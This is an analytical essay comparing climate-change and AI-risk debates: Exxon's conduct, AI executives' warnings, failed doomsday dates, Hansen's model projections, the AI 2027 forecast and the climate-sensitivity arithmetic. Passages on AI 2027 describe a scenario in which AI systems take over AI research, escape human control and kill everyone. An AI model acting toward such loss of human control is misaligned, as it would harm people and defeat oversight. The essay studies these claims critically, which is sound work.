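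In the second paper, Baum focused on preventing the spread of misinformation about superintelligence, because people find it hard to give up false beliefs. This approach makes sense for a claim such as "smoking is harmless", but with superintelligence, somebody would have to decide in advance which claims about an unbuilt technology were false.

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined "AI risk denial" as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He adapted the wording from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. He argued that climate denial had caused dangerous delays, that denial of AI risk could do the same, and that people should call it out. He also expected AI to leave less time to correct mistakes than climate change would. If climate change were like the fastest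 kind of AI takeoff, he wrote, the temperature would rise by 100 degrees in a week.

The definition requires a consensus that people can deny. As evidence of one, Yampolskiy cited open letters signed by thousands of practitioners and the agreement of the "AI safety community". He discounted the views of most AI researchers because building AI and making it safe are different specialities. He had a point, since an expert on cement, in his example, may know nothing about where to put emergency exits. But researchers mostly join the AI safety community because they are already worried, so a consensus drawn from it largely leaves out people who doubt the risk.

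Yampolskiy reserved "denial" for people who reject any risk from existing systems. He thought "skepticism" was a reasonable word for doubts about future superintelligent systems, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He called the skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings", though he also collected the descriptions some of them had used for people like him, including "crypto-religious", "paranoid" and "AI weenies".

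### Companies that warn about their own products

Exxon reassured the public about its products, while the leaders of the largest AI companies are doing nearly the opposite. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Elon Musk, who runs another AI company, posted "Dario is right". Bhattacharya and Bera noted in the Mint newsletter that the billionaires in charge were all saying the research should cool down.

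Meyer acknowledged this difference and also noted what he saw as another, that climate change is a verifiable risk and AI catastrophe is not yet one. Robson responded to the first by remarking that some people might take insiders' worries as a sign that the risks of AI are real, unlike those of "mild mostly natural warming". But if insiders' worries are evidence, so are those of Black and Cohen, who worked for an oil company and reported that the greenhouse effect was not harmless, though they had good reason to hope it was.

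The contrast changes what advocates can accuse AI companies of. Anthropic's chief executive writes essays about the general danger, so nobody can say the company concealed it. The accusation has to be that the companies understand the danger and develop and sell the technology anyway. The futurist Alex Steffen makes a version of this accusation in *Is AI digital coal?* (2026), where he writes that people in the industry believe they are creating existential risks while their companies rehearse how to keep their value after an AI disaster. Exxon's dishonesty is easy to recognise. An executive who warns loudly and keeps selling may be a hypocrite, or he may sincerely believe that a rival would do it worse, which is harder to judge.

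A company could still hide something narrower, such as the results of a particular safety test. Hiding such results would resemble the Exxon case more than Amodei's public warnings do, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it. Coxon's complaint that Anthropic was rushing was about the company's conduct, and its leaders had already made the general danger public.

Kayser-Bril, who heads journalism at AlgorithmWatch in Berlin, thinks the warnings themselves are the deception. He says companies that face bad evidence about their products usually say more research is needed, as Meta and YouTube did in litigation over addictive design in 2026, whereas AI executives talk about machines that might one day end civilisation. He argues that this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and makes the companies seem the only ones able to control what they have built.

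Kayser-Bril points to the timing as evidence. Before 2023, government documents about AI risk dealt with proven problems and did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the sentence about extinction from the *Statement on AI Risk* and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. Months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He also notes that Musk and other executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not observe one themselves.

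The sequence is suggestive, but several facts don't fit it well. Kayser-Bril attributes the May 2023 statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They signed it, but a nonprofit published it, and many signatories had no AI products to sell. Marketing doesn't explain why Hinton left Google or Coxon left Anthropic. Talk of extreme risks has also brought AI companies new obligations. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, which takes a similar view to Kayser-Bril's, describes US requirements that developers of the largest models share technical information with the government and show that the models stay within safety limits. A company trying to avoid regulation would have been taking an odd risk by telling lawmakers that its product might kill everyone.

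Kayser-Bril himself observes that even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. AI company leaders who emphasize such risks may be using a tactic that no other industry thought of, or they may be frightened, or both.

His complaint about attention is stronger than his account of motives, because it holds whether the executives are cynical or sincere. Politicians have limited time, and rules against a future superintelligence do not help someone whom a biased system denied a loan last week.

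### Arguments for delay

Some people accept that a danger is real and still argue against doing much about it. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb et al., 2020) identifies 12 such arguments in the climate debate and sorts them into four strategies: redirecting responsibility to others, promoting solutions that change little, stressing the downsides of action, and giving up on the problem as impossible to solve. The paper distinguishes all of these from denial of the science.

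The scheme fits AI surprisingly well, although it sometimes catches unexpected people:

| Strategy | Climate example | A comparable position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Other countries must cut emissions first | Amodei proposed that the whole industry coordinate its pace, while Anthropic committed on its own only to outside evaluators |
| Promote solutions that change little | Voluntary targets instead of regulation | Von der Leyen praised the companies' voluntary rules |
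| Stress the downsides | Climate policy will destroy jobs | Senior researchers worried, Yampolskiy reports, that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI would hurt the field's development and funding |
| Surrender | Society cannot change in time | Hinton called a pause in research "utterly unrealistic" |

The table puts Hinton, an advocate, beside people who say that cutting emissions is hopeless, but he was probably just describing competition between companies and countries as he saw it. Amodei's position is ambiguous in the same way, because governments that put off cutting carbon also pointed to their rivals, and their argument also had some truth in it.

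The researchers who listed common arguments for delaying climate action wrote in Carbon Brief's *How discourses of delay are used to slow climate action* that each contains "a grain of truth". Altiorem's *Discourses of climate delay*, a summary of their paper, adds that worries about jobs and living standards are legitimate but become a delaying tactic when people exaggerate them or ignore the benefits of acting. Pflieger and De Pryck (2023), in *Contextualizing discourses of climate delay*, replied that researchers need to look at the context in which people use an argument. Lamb and Mattila (2025), in *Intent in climate delay discourses*, reviewed ways to judge whether someone intends to delay policy or is voicing a legitimate concern.

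The scheme cannot classify someone who doubts the danger itself. Emily Bender doesn't accept that extinction is a serious prospect, though her wish to concentrate on "real harms" may look like a distraction from it. A critic who calls her argument a delaying tactic has to assume that the danger is real and urgent.

### Money and motives

In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on elections. The network opposes AI regulation that its backers consider too strict.

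That is lobbying, which falls short of organised doubt. A company can believe that a danger is real and that a particular law is a bad way to deal with it. Oil companies did both. Besides casting doubt on the science, Exxon planned in 1989 to put more emphasis on the costs of climate policy, and its message about costs could have been honest. To show organised doubt about AI, critics would need documents showing that companies paid for claims their own researchers had found to be false. Nobody has published memos like Exxon's from an AI company. This is only mildly reassuring, since journalists uncovered Cohen's memo 33 years after he wrote it.

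In a TRT World report on the 2023 study, Oreskes distinguishes the "hype and spin" that companies use to sell things from an "outright lie" about facts. Most of what people complain about in the AI industry, from exaggerated warnings to exaggerated promises, looks like hype by this definition. A lie requires the speaker to know that the claim is false, and Exxon's documents matter because they show that the company knew this.

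Funding is weak evidence of which side is right. Robson complains of "lavishly-funded" climate activism, but generous funding does not make the activists wrong. ExxonMobil's advertisements would have been just as false if a charity had paid for them, and a paid lobbyist who says that a proposed AI law would achieve nothing may be correct.

Motives matter more when listeners cannot check a claim and must rely on the speaker. People usually give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, which is why Cohen's memo is so persuasive and why Coxon's lost equity attracted notice. Amodei's warnings are harder to weigh because they might invite regulation that hurts Anthropic but also, as Kayser-Bril argues, make its products sound powerful and its managers responsible. Even a warning that goes against the speaker's interests shows only that the speaker believes it, so Coxon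 may be sincere and still be wrong about what AI will do.

### Who counts as a denier

"Denier" is a fair word for someone who rejects a well-established finding and has no answer to the evidence for it. The word fit ExxonMobil's executives by the early 2000s, because several lines of evidence had converged and their own scientists had contributed to some of them. It did not fit Newell in 1982, because he proposed a mechanism that others could test, and Cohen's group tested it. That test strengthened the consensus, and a climate scientist who had called Newell a denier would have skipped it.

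In the AI debate, the word "denier" might fit someone who insists that today's systems cause no harm at all, because people can check that claim against the record. It doesn't yet fit someone who thinks that a superintelligent machine is impossible, or that engineers would be able to switch one off. Those questions are in dispute, and using the word treats one side's answer as established fact. Even advocates who are confident of that answer should want doubters to keep raising specific objections, as Newell did, because testing those objections could make the case for the danger as strong as the case for warming.

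President Trump's word "hoax" is just as unhelpful from the other side. Harlan notes that he calls climate change a hoax, and according to Meyer he has said the same of fears about AI. A hoax is a deliberate deception, so the charge requires evidence that the people giving the warning don't believe it. On climate, Exxon's files are evidence against the charge. The company's scientists reached the same conclusion as everyone else in memos they did not expect the public to read, even though their employer would have welcomed a different answer. On AI, nobody has produced evidence that Hinton or Coxon is pretending to be worried.

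## The skeptics' argument from failed doomsday dates

Skeptics who hear themselves compared with climate deniers often answer that the climate alarm has a poor record of its own. Their argument has five steps:

1. Officials and campaigners gave dates for a climate catastrophe.
2. The dates passed, and no catastrophe came.
3. The same people went on demanding the same government action.
4. Warnings about AI take the same form, and some of the same people give them.
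5. So the public should discount them.

Anyone can check the skeptics' claims about failed dates against the record. Their comparison with AI depends on what advocates have predicted, and their conclusion could be false even if their premises were true.

### Who makes the argument

The Dossier's essay of June 2026 comes closest to stating all five steps. It says that predictions of ice-free Arctics, drowned coastal cities and hundreds of millions of climate refugees came with "confident dates attached", and that "the dates passed, but the demands did not recede". But it gives none of the dates and names nobody who set one. It names people and institutions that have warned about both dangers, including McKibben, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, without quoting a failed date from any of them.

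In October 2026 Chris Talgo made a similar argument in Townhall, a conservative news site. Talgo is editorial director at the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science. He wrote that Americans had begun to doubt the climate alarm after years of dire predictions that "never came close to coming true", and that many were now falling for a new alarm about AI and data centres. He gave no examples of the predictions either. His most specific point was that some older data centres used a lot of water for cooling but closed-loop systems had solved the problem. That may answer a complaint about resources, but it is irrelevant to whether people could lose control of an AI system.

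Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, from April 2026, describes how people have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, one after another, to end civilization. It concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply", and dates this demand to the years after the First World War. In the nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. After 1918 nearly every commentator feared that more powerful weapons would destroy civilization.

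Palladium concedes that people should judge each prediction by its own reasoning, so its theory of why such warnings spread could be correct whether or not AI is dangerous. The weapons scare is also an odd example of a false alarm. Palladium quotes a 1932 book on mining by T. A. Rickard, who thought humanity might destroy itself with its own inventions but treated the outcome as an open question. Within fifteen years, the great powers had bombed dozens of cities to rubble and the United States had dropped two atomic bombs.

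Peter Thiel, a technology investor and founder of the data company Palantir, gave four closed lectures about the Antichrist in San Francisco in 2025. In leaked recordings of the first, on 15 September, he says that the Antichrist of this century is a Luddite who wants to stop all science. "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer," he adds, according to Gizmodo. He meant Greta Thunberg, the Swedish climate activist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone and whose work Thiel once funded. Fortune (2026) reports that Thiel has repeatedly called Thunberg typical of the "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

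Thiel objects to regulation as the remedy for existential risk, not to failed dates, so his objection would apply even to a warning that was right. An Agence France-Presse report on SpaceDaily describes his Antichrist as someone who warns of existential risk nonstop and calls for strong regulation. Thiel also sees financial regulation as a sign of an emerging world government that such a figure could take over, which makes his objection an apocalyptic warning too.

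### Checking the dates

Skeptics' lists of failed doomsday dates nearly always include an Associated Press story from June 1989. It reported that Noel Brown, director of the New York office of the United Nations Environment Programme, had said rising seas could wipe entire nations off the Earth if the warming trend did not reverse by 2000. Fox News' *10 times experts predicted the world would end by now* lists the story first.

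Snopes' *Did UN Official Say Nations Would Vanish* (2019) confirms that the agency reported this, but notes that Brown was not a climate scientist and did not say the nations would be gone by 2000. That year was the deadline for reversing the trend, and the flooding would come later. The studies behind the story worked out what one or two metres of sea-level rise would do to places such as Bangladesh and the Maldives, but did not predict that much rise by 2000.

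That defence does not clear Brown entirely. Truth or Fiction, another fact-checking site, reproduces the article, in which he also gives governments a "10-year window of opportunity" to solve the problem before it escapes human control. Setting a deadline for the last chance to act is also a dated doomsday prediction, and this one was wrong. Emissions kept rising after 2000, but the warming scientists expect by the end of this century has since come down, so the problem had not escaped human control.

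Brown's deadline, which has long passed, did not come from climate scientists. Snopes found no ten-year window in the studies. Zeke Hausfather, a climate researcher, told the site that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected 0.66 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 under high emissions, with a range of 0.31 to 1.1 metres. In 2013 the IPCC's estimate was 0.74 metres, only slightly higher.

Mostafa Tolba, Brown's superior and the head of the UN environment agency, is a better example for the skeptics. AgWeb's *Doomsday Addiction*, a list of failed predictions, quotes his 1982 warning of a possible environmental catastrophe in less than 20 years, with devastation "as complete, as irreversible as any nuclear holocaust". No such catastrophe happened. Tolba was talking about the environment in general, but the public had good reason to think that the head of a UN agency spoke for the experts.

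A few scientists did predict that Arctic summer ice would soon disappear. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, Al Gore said that work by the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski suggested a 75 percent chance of an ice-free period in summer within five to seven years. Maslowski told reporters he did not know where the percentage had come from, although he had suggested that the summer ice might disappear that soon. Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice specialist at the University of Cambridge, expected the summer ice to disappear by about 2015 or 2016.

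Both men were wrong. In September 2012 the ice shrank to about 3.4 million square kilometres, a record low at the time, but researchers usually call the ocean ice-free only below 1 million. Most of their colleagues had not agreed with them. In 2013 the IPCC considered a nearly ice-free September likely before mid-century only under its highest emissions path. The ice had, however, been shrinking faster than most of the standard models projected.

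In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that young people felt "the world is gonna end in 12 years" without action on climate change. The number comes from an October 2018 report by the IPCC. It said that keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from their 2010 level by 2030, then twelve years away, and reaching net zero around 2050. The IPCC did not say that the world would end. Ocasio-Cortez later said that she hadn't meant it literally. The date is still more than three years away, so it cannot yet count as a failed doomsday date.

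Thunberg's best-known date comes from a June 2018 tweet, in which she wrote that, according to a top climate scientist, climate change would wipe out humanity "unless we stop using fossil fuels over the next five years". Full Fact's *Greta Thunberg didn’t predict the world would end in June 2023* explains that she was quoting a website's article about a speech by James Anderson, a Harvard professor of atmospheric chemistry. The website had relied on a magazine report of the speech and misunderstood it. Thunberg, who later deleted the tweet, had not said that the world would end in 2023, but the claim she repeated about missing the deadline was wild, and mainstream climate science did not support it.

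In three of these five cases, critics later quoted a deadline for action as the date of the disaster. Campaigners share the blame for this misreading, because "five years left" sounds much like a prediction that disaster will strike once the five years are up.

### Why people remember the worst forecasts

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed a set of forecasts of catastrophic climate change. They point out that people can observe such forecasts only when they fail, which makes them hard to evaluate in the usual way. They also found that forecasts mentioning uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists did. The media's preference for non-scientists might therefore come from a dislike of uncertainty rather than of science.

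Famous forecasts may be a biased sample. A skeptic who collects the predictions that everybody remembers may find mostly those made without error bars by people who are not scientists. Most of these would fail, but that is weak evidence of how often scientists' own projections fail.

Rode and Fischbeck also criticise the many scientists who want to appear unanimous. Appearing unanimous may make the danger seem more serious, but it can cost scientists credibility.

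### Seventeen projections

Judging how well scientists' forecasts did requires gathering the published ones, including those that have been forgotten. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues looked for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both future global temperature and the forcing behind it. They found 11 papers with 14 projections, the earliest from 1970, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports. They compared all 17 with the temperatures measured after publication, up to 2017 at the latest.

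On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 model projections matched observed warming within the margin of error. Of the other seven, four projected too much warming and three too little. On the test that allows for differences between projected and actual forcing, which Supran's group later applied to Exxon's projections, 14 of the 17 matched. Most of the models overestimated future carbon dioxide, a few by as much as 40 parts per million.

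These results deserve some caution. Gavin Schmidt, one of the four researchers, works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model, so he was partly evaluating his own institute's work, although the team published its data and code. Some projections were also right partly by luck. Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, notes that a 1970 paper by J. Murray Mitchell got the temperature right because it overestimated the climate's sensitivity and underestimated the forcing, and the errors cancelled out.

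The early projections are still impressive, because the recent trend pointed the other way. In 1972 the British meteorologist J. S. Sawyer predicted about 0.6°C of warming by 2000, at a time when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. It warmed by about 0.5°C. The least accurate projection came from a 1971 paper by S. I. Rasool and Stephen Schneider, which used a model that responded far too weakly to carbon dioxide. Schneider identified the error in 1975, and his new projection in 1981 was much more accurate. People whose doomsday predictions fail seldom publish such corrections.

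Some skeptics still speak as if nobody had done these tests. Science and Culture Today quotes Jay Richards, who calls the odds people give for human extinction from AI a "Nostradamus-style" prophecy and says that model users can't even predict the future temperature accurately. He is wrong about temperature predictions, though his criticism of the extinction odds may be fair.

### Hansen's three scenarios

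Skeptics most often attack the projections that James Hansen published in 1988, the year of his Senate testimony. He and his colleagues ran their climate model on three assumptions about future greenhouse gases. They wrote that emissions in Scenario A must eventually prove higher than reality, that Scenario B was perhaps the most plausible, and that Scenario C involved more drastic cuts than people had generally imagined. The table gives the comparison published in 2018 by RealClimate, a blog written by climate scientists. Each warming rate has a margin of ±0.03°C.

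| Scenario | Growth in forcing compared with reality | Projected warming per decade, 1984–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Almost twice as much | 0.33°C |
| B | 20 to 30 percent too much | 0.28°C |
| C | About 40 percent too little | 0.16°C |
| Measured | | 0.19 to 0.21°C |

Actual forcing and warming both fell between Scenarios B and C. RealClimate estimated what the model would have projected with the correct forcing. Reducing Scenario B's 0.28°C per decade by 20 to 30 percent gives 0.20 to 0.22°C, close to the measured rate.

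Hausfather and colleagues, who started the comparison in 1988, reached a slightly less favorable result. They found that Scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54 percent but the growth in forcing by only 27 percent. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so by this rough estimate Hansen's model would still have been about a fifth too warm with the right forcing. That excess is within the margin of error, but the likely cause is that the model was too sensitive to carbon dioxide. It warmed by 4.2°C for a doubling, and RealClimate suggests that 3.6°C would have fitted better.

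Skeptics are therefore right that Scenario B projected too much warming. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who argued in 2008 that Hansen had "overshot the mark", repeated the point in a comment on Schmidt's article. He also wrote that it made no sense to fault Hansen for failing to foresee energy use and policy, which concedes most of what Hansen's defenders say. McKitrick and Christy (2018), in *The Hansen forecasts 30 years later*, object that 2017 is a misleading year to end the comparison. El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, had raised the measured temperatures, and the volcanic eruptions in the model did not match the real ones.

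RealClimate's figures are trends over 34 years, so the last year affects them less, but it still affects them. Temperatures since then have favored Hansen's forecast. In a comparison updated in January 2026, RealClimate describes measured temperatures as just a little below Scenario B, without any correction for forcing. Hansen still makes dated forecasts. In June, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026) projected in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* that 2026 would set a global temperature record, which anyone can check in a few months. They also stated the physical assumption behind the forecast, a high climate sensitivity.

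RealClimate also describes how easily a projection can be made to look like a failed prediction. Pat Michaels, a climatologist who later worked at the Cato Institute, told Congress that Hansen's predictions had been wrong by 300 percent. According to the blog, he showed a graph from which he had erased Scenarios B and C, leaving only the line that Hansen's team had said would prove too high.

### Thresholds in degrees

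Campaigners often defend their deadlines by pointing to tipping points. In a 2022 paper in *Science*, David Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed the evidence on 16 parts of the climate system that may have tipping points, and estimated a warming threshold for each, with a range. Their best estimate for the Greenland ice sheet is 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with a range of 0.8 to 3°C, and the ice would take thousands of years to melt once the threshold is passed. Their best estimate for the Atlantic overturning current is about 4°C, with a range of 1.4 to 8°C.

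Nobody can turn such a threshold into a calendar date without assuming a path for emissions. In the model study of the Atlantic current, the odds of a collapse depended on future emissions. A slogan such as "twelve years to save the planet" leaves out that assumption, the range of estimates and how slowly the effects would unfold.

Skeptics can fairly answer that thresholds like these are hard to refute. The world has already passed the low end of the Greenland range, but the ice sheet's survival to 2100 would not refute the claim, because the paper's estimate for its loss runs to thousands of years. Researchers have to test the claim instead by studying how the ice behaved in past warm periods and whether models reproduce that behavior. This work is slow and gives campaigners no deadline.

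### From climate dates to AI warnings

Brown's failure is a good reason to distrust anyone who sets deadlines the way he did, but it is not evidence against the IPCC's sea-level figure, which other people produced using other methods.

The same reasoning applies to AI. A skeptic who wants to use the climate record has to find AI warnings that resemble Brown's. Some do. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) quotes a documentary trailer in which someone claims to know people working on AI risk "who don't expect their children to make it to high school". The trailer doesn't give the children's ages, but the remark still amounts to a prediction of doomsday within about fifteen years, with no stated reason or condition. As with climate, a film-maker cutting a trailer has little reason to include a speaker who dwells on uncertainty.

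Slogans of this kind can do harm beyond damaging credibility. Abrams reports that the suspect in a petrol-bomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 had told podcast interviewers that AI would probably end the human race.

Other warnings are more careful. In 2023 Hinton expected AI to become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years. Science and Culture Today quotes a senior safety leader at Anthropic who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. The table sorts these warnings by what could prove them wrong.

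| Warning | Date | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) | None | Nothing in particular |
| Children who won't reach high school | Implied, within about fifteen years | The children reach high school |
| Hinton: AI smarter than people | 2028 to 2043 | No such system by 2043 |
| Anthropic safety leader: a chance of more than 10 percent that AI kills everyone | About 2036 | Very little, since the likeliest outcome is that people survive |

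None of these is a projection in the climate sense, which is an estimate of what follows from a given input. But only the remark about the children closely resembles the failed climate slogans.

Skeptics often say that AI safety advocates have already raised false alarms. They rarely quote a failed prediction, and such predictions are hard to find. OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but it was worried about misuse such as fake news, not human extinction. A better example is from 2023, when The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with at least 10²³ calculations, because such models might pose an existential risk if their goals were badly wrong. By outside estimates, Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download, and no such disaster followed. The proposal was not a prediction, but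 its threshold looks far too low today.

Uneventful releases are evidence against predictions of disaster, but how strong that evidence is depends on the prediction. If each new generation of AI had a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the probability of five harmless generations in a row would be 59 percent (0.9⁵). If the chance were 50 percent, that probability would be only 3 percent. Even a short run of harmless models is therefore strong evidence against near-certain disaster, but weak evidence against the view that disaster is unlikely and still worth preventing.

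### A forecast that its authors scored

The Dossier's most serious charge is that the prophecy of AI doom is "structured to be unfalsifiable". It says alarmists treat layoffs as proof of the danger, and if no layoffs come, they say they caught the danger in time or that it is late. But the same essay calls the claim that AI is destroying jobs "testable right now" and cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found stability and no major disruption across the economy. A claim cannot be both testable and unfalsifiable. The Yale researchers tested a claim about employment, and their results can't show whether people will lose control of AI.

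The charge carries more weight against advocates who won't give dates. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects the catastrophe, so no missed date can prove him wrong, but others also have one less way to check his claim.

In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI during 2027 and soon far surpass people. It has two endings. In one, the companies race ahead and the AI kills everyone, and in the other they slow down and keep control. The scenario includes figures for AI's progress along the way, so the group could compare them with events. The group concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

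At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a milestone it set for spring 2027, two years after publication, would arrive after about three years, in spring or summer 2028. At 75 percent, it would arrive around the end of 2027. Such a forecast was too fast, but much less wrong than Tolba's.

Hansen's Scenario B scored almost the same as *AI 2027*. It overestimated warming by 54 percent, so the real warming was about 65 percent (1/1.54) of what it predicted. Climate scientists could put the real forcing into Hansen's model and find out how much of the error came from his guesses about emissions and how much from his physics. No one can do the same for *AI 2027*, because it has no tested formula that turns inputs such as computing power into capabilities, let alone into a catastrophe. A low score might come from wrong guesses about the inputs or from a misunderstanding of how AI improves.

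The score also covers only the least controversial part of the story. Many skeptics would agree that AI improved quickly in 2025. They doubt that AI systems will then speed up their own development so much that people lose control, and the events of 2025 could not settle that. The authors also graded their own work, so the result would be stronger if outsiders repeated the grading.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which people forecast the risks of human catastrophe along with nearer events, and it tried to plan for outside scoring from the start. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that organisers will be able to compare forecasts for 2024, 2030 and 2050 and learn whether people who are right about the near future are also right about the distant one. The full answer won't be available until 2050, but the forecasters cannot revise their answers once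 the results are in.

### False alarms and alarms that people acted on

A predicted disaster may fail to happen because people prevented it. The Dossier mocks this explanation as an excuse, and sometimes it is one, but the excess warming in Hansen's Scenario B shows that it can also be true. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, when chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer and also trap heat, were still spreading quickly. Their growth slowed sharply after the 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted them. RealClimate calculates that the expected CFC growth that never happened accounts for nearly all of Scenario B's excess forcing. Scenario B, one of the most criticised climate projections, was therefore too warm largely because governments had acted on warnings about the ozone layer.

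AgWeb says that worries about acid rain in the 1980s gave way to new ones about heat and sea levels. But in 1990 the US Congress ordered power plants to cut the sulphur pollution that causes acid rain, and they did.

The Y2K bug is a less clear case. Programmers spent years repairing software that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The repairs may have averted a disaster, but some countries that had prepared much less also had few failures, so part of the alarm was probably excessive.

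The excuse works if people can point to the action and measure its effect. Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, and they saw the levels stop rising. Brown cannot use the excuse, because carbon dioxide emissions kept rising through his ten-year window and beyond. The scientists who expected an ice-free Arctic by 2016 cannot use it either.

Advocates of AI regulation may soon need to distinguish a false warning from a prevented disaster. If governments restrict the most powerful systems and no catastrophe follows, skeptics will call the warning false and advocates will say that the rules worked. Neither side will have an equivalent of the CFC measurements to settle the argument. Advocates who want credit for preventing a disaster will have to say beforehand, as Hansen did with his three scenarios, what they expect to happen with and without the rules, in terms others can measure. *AI 2027*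 has one ending for each choice, but the endings differ in whether humans lose control of AI, which nobody can yet measure.

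## What climate science measures and what AI risk research measures

Critics could test Hansen's scenarios because climate scientists can quantify every step between burning fuel and warming the planet, either by measuring it or by calculating it from physics. AI researchers have started to build a similar set of numbers, but it does not extend to the catastrophe that advocates warn about.

### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a degree

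People put roughly 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide into the air each year, mostly by burning fossil fuels and partly by clearing forests. About 7.8 billion tonnes raises the concentration by one part per million (ppm), so the level would rise by more than 5 ppm a year if all the gas stayed in the air. It rises by about 2.5 ppm because plants, soils and oceans absorb about half. Scientists on Mauna Loa, where Keeling took his measurements, recorded an average of about 427 ppm in 2025. Air bubbles trapped in Antarctic ice show that the level was about 280 ppm before industrialisation.

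To turn a concentration into a radiative forcing, climate scientists can use the formula that Supran's group applied to Exxon's projections:

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

With C at 427 and C₀ at 280, the ratio is 1.525 and its natural logarithm is 0.422, so the forcing is 2.26 watts per square metre. A doubling of carbon dioxide gives 3.71, so the carbon dioxide that people have added so far has about 61 percent of the effect of a doubling. If climate sensitivity is 3°C, the long-run warming is 61 percent of that, or about 1.8°C.

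The formula contains a logarithm because of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. At the centre of its main absorption band, the gas already blocks nearly all the radiation, so adding more makes little difference there. Absorption weakens roughly exponentially towards the edges of the band, so each doubling of the concentration widens the blocked part by about the same amount and adds about the same forcing.

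Gunnar Myhre and colleagues obtained the 5.35 in 1998 by running detailed radiation calculations for many concentrations and fitting a simple curve to the results. Nobody tuned the calculations to match the temperature record. They start from absorption lines that physicists measure in laboratories, so the formula can help to predict temperatures as well as describe them. Outdoor measurements that Daniel Feldman and colleagues reported in 2015 agreed with the calculations. While carbon dioxide rose by 22 ppm, instruments in Oklahoma and Alaska showed its effect on the infrared reaching the ground growing by about 0.2 watts per square metre per decade.

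The world has warmed by about 1.4°C so far, less than the 1.8°C in the example. The IPCC's 2021 assessment estimated that in 2019 methane, nitrous oxide and other long-lived greenhouse gases added about 1.2 watts per square metre to carbon dioxide's forcing, and ozone added about 0.5. Aerosols, small particles that come mostly from burning fuel, reduced the forcing by about 1.1, with a range of 0.4 to 1.7, by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. On these estimates the total forcing is somewhat larger than carbon dioxide's alone, so the main reason for the shortfall in warming is that the oceans are still warming up. Thousands of drifting floats measure the heat the oceans absorb.

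The 1.8°C estimate also depends on the concentration staying at 427 ppm for centuries. If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the concentration would fall, and the temperature would probably stay close to what it was when emissions ended.

### Where the 3°C comes from

If nothing else changed, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Feedbacks do the rest. Suppose each degree of warming causes a further fraction f of a degree, which causes more warming in turn. The total is then

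warming = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

An f of 0.5 gives 2.4°C of warming, 0.6 gives 3°C and 0.7 gives 4°C. A small change in f therefore changes the warming a lot, and an increase changes it more than an equal decrease. If f reached 1, the warming would have no limit, but scientists are confident that f is well below 1.

They estimate sensitivity in three ways. One is to study the feedbacks individually, using satellites and detailed models to find out how much more water vapour warmer air holds, how much less sunlight the Earth reflects as ice melts, and what clouds do. Another is to use the warming since the nineteenth century:

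sensitivity = forcing from a doubling × warming so far / (forcing so far − heat going into the oceans)

The IPCC's 2021 assessment used about 1.03°C for the warming, 2.2 watts per square metre for the forcing, 0.6 for the heat uptake and 3.9 for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which is slightly higher than the simple formula gives. These values imply about 2.5°C of warming per doubling. That is probably too low, because parts of the Pacific and the Southern Ocean have warmed slowly so far, and clouds over those regions reflect a lot of sunlight.

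The third way is to look at ancient climates. At the coldest point of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, carbon dioxide was around 190 ppm and the planet was roughly 5 to 7°C colder than before industrialisation. After allowing for the sunlight that the ice sheets reflected, scientists can estimate how strongly the temperature responded.

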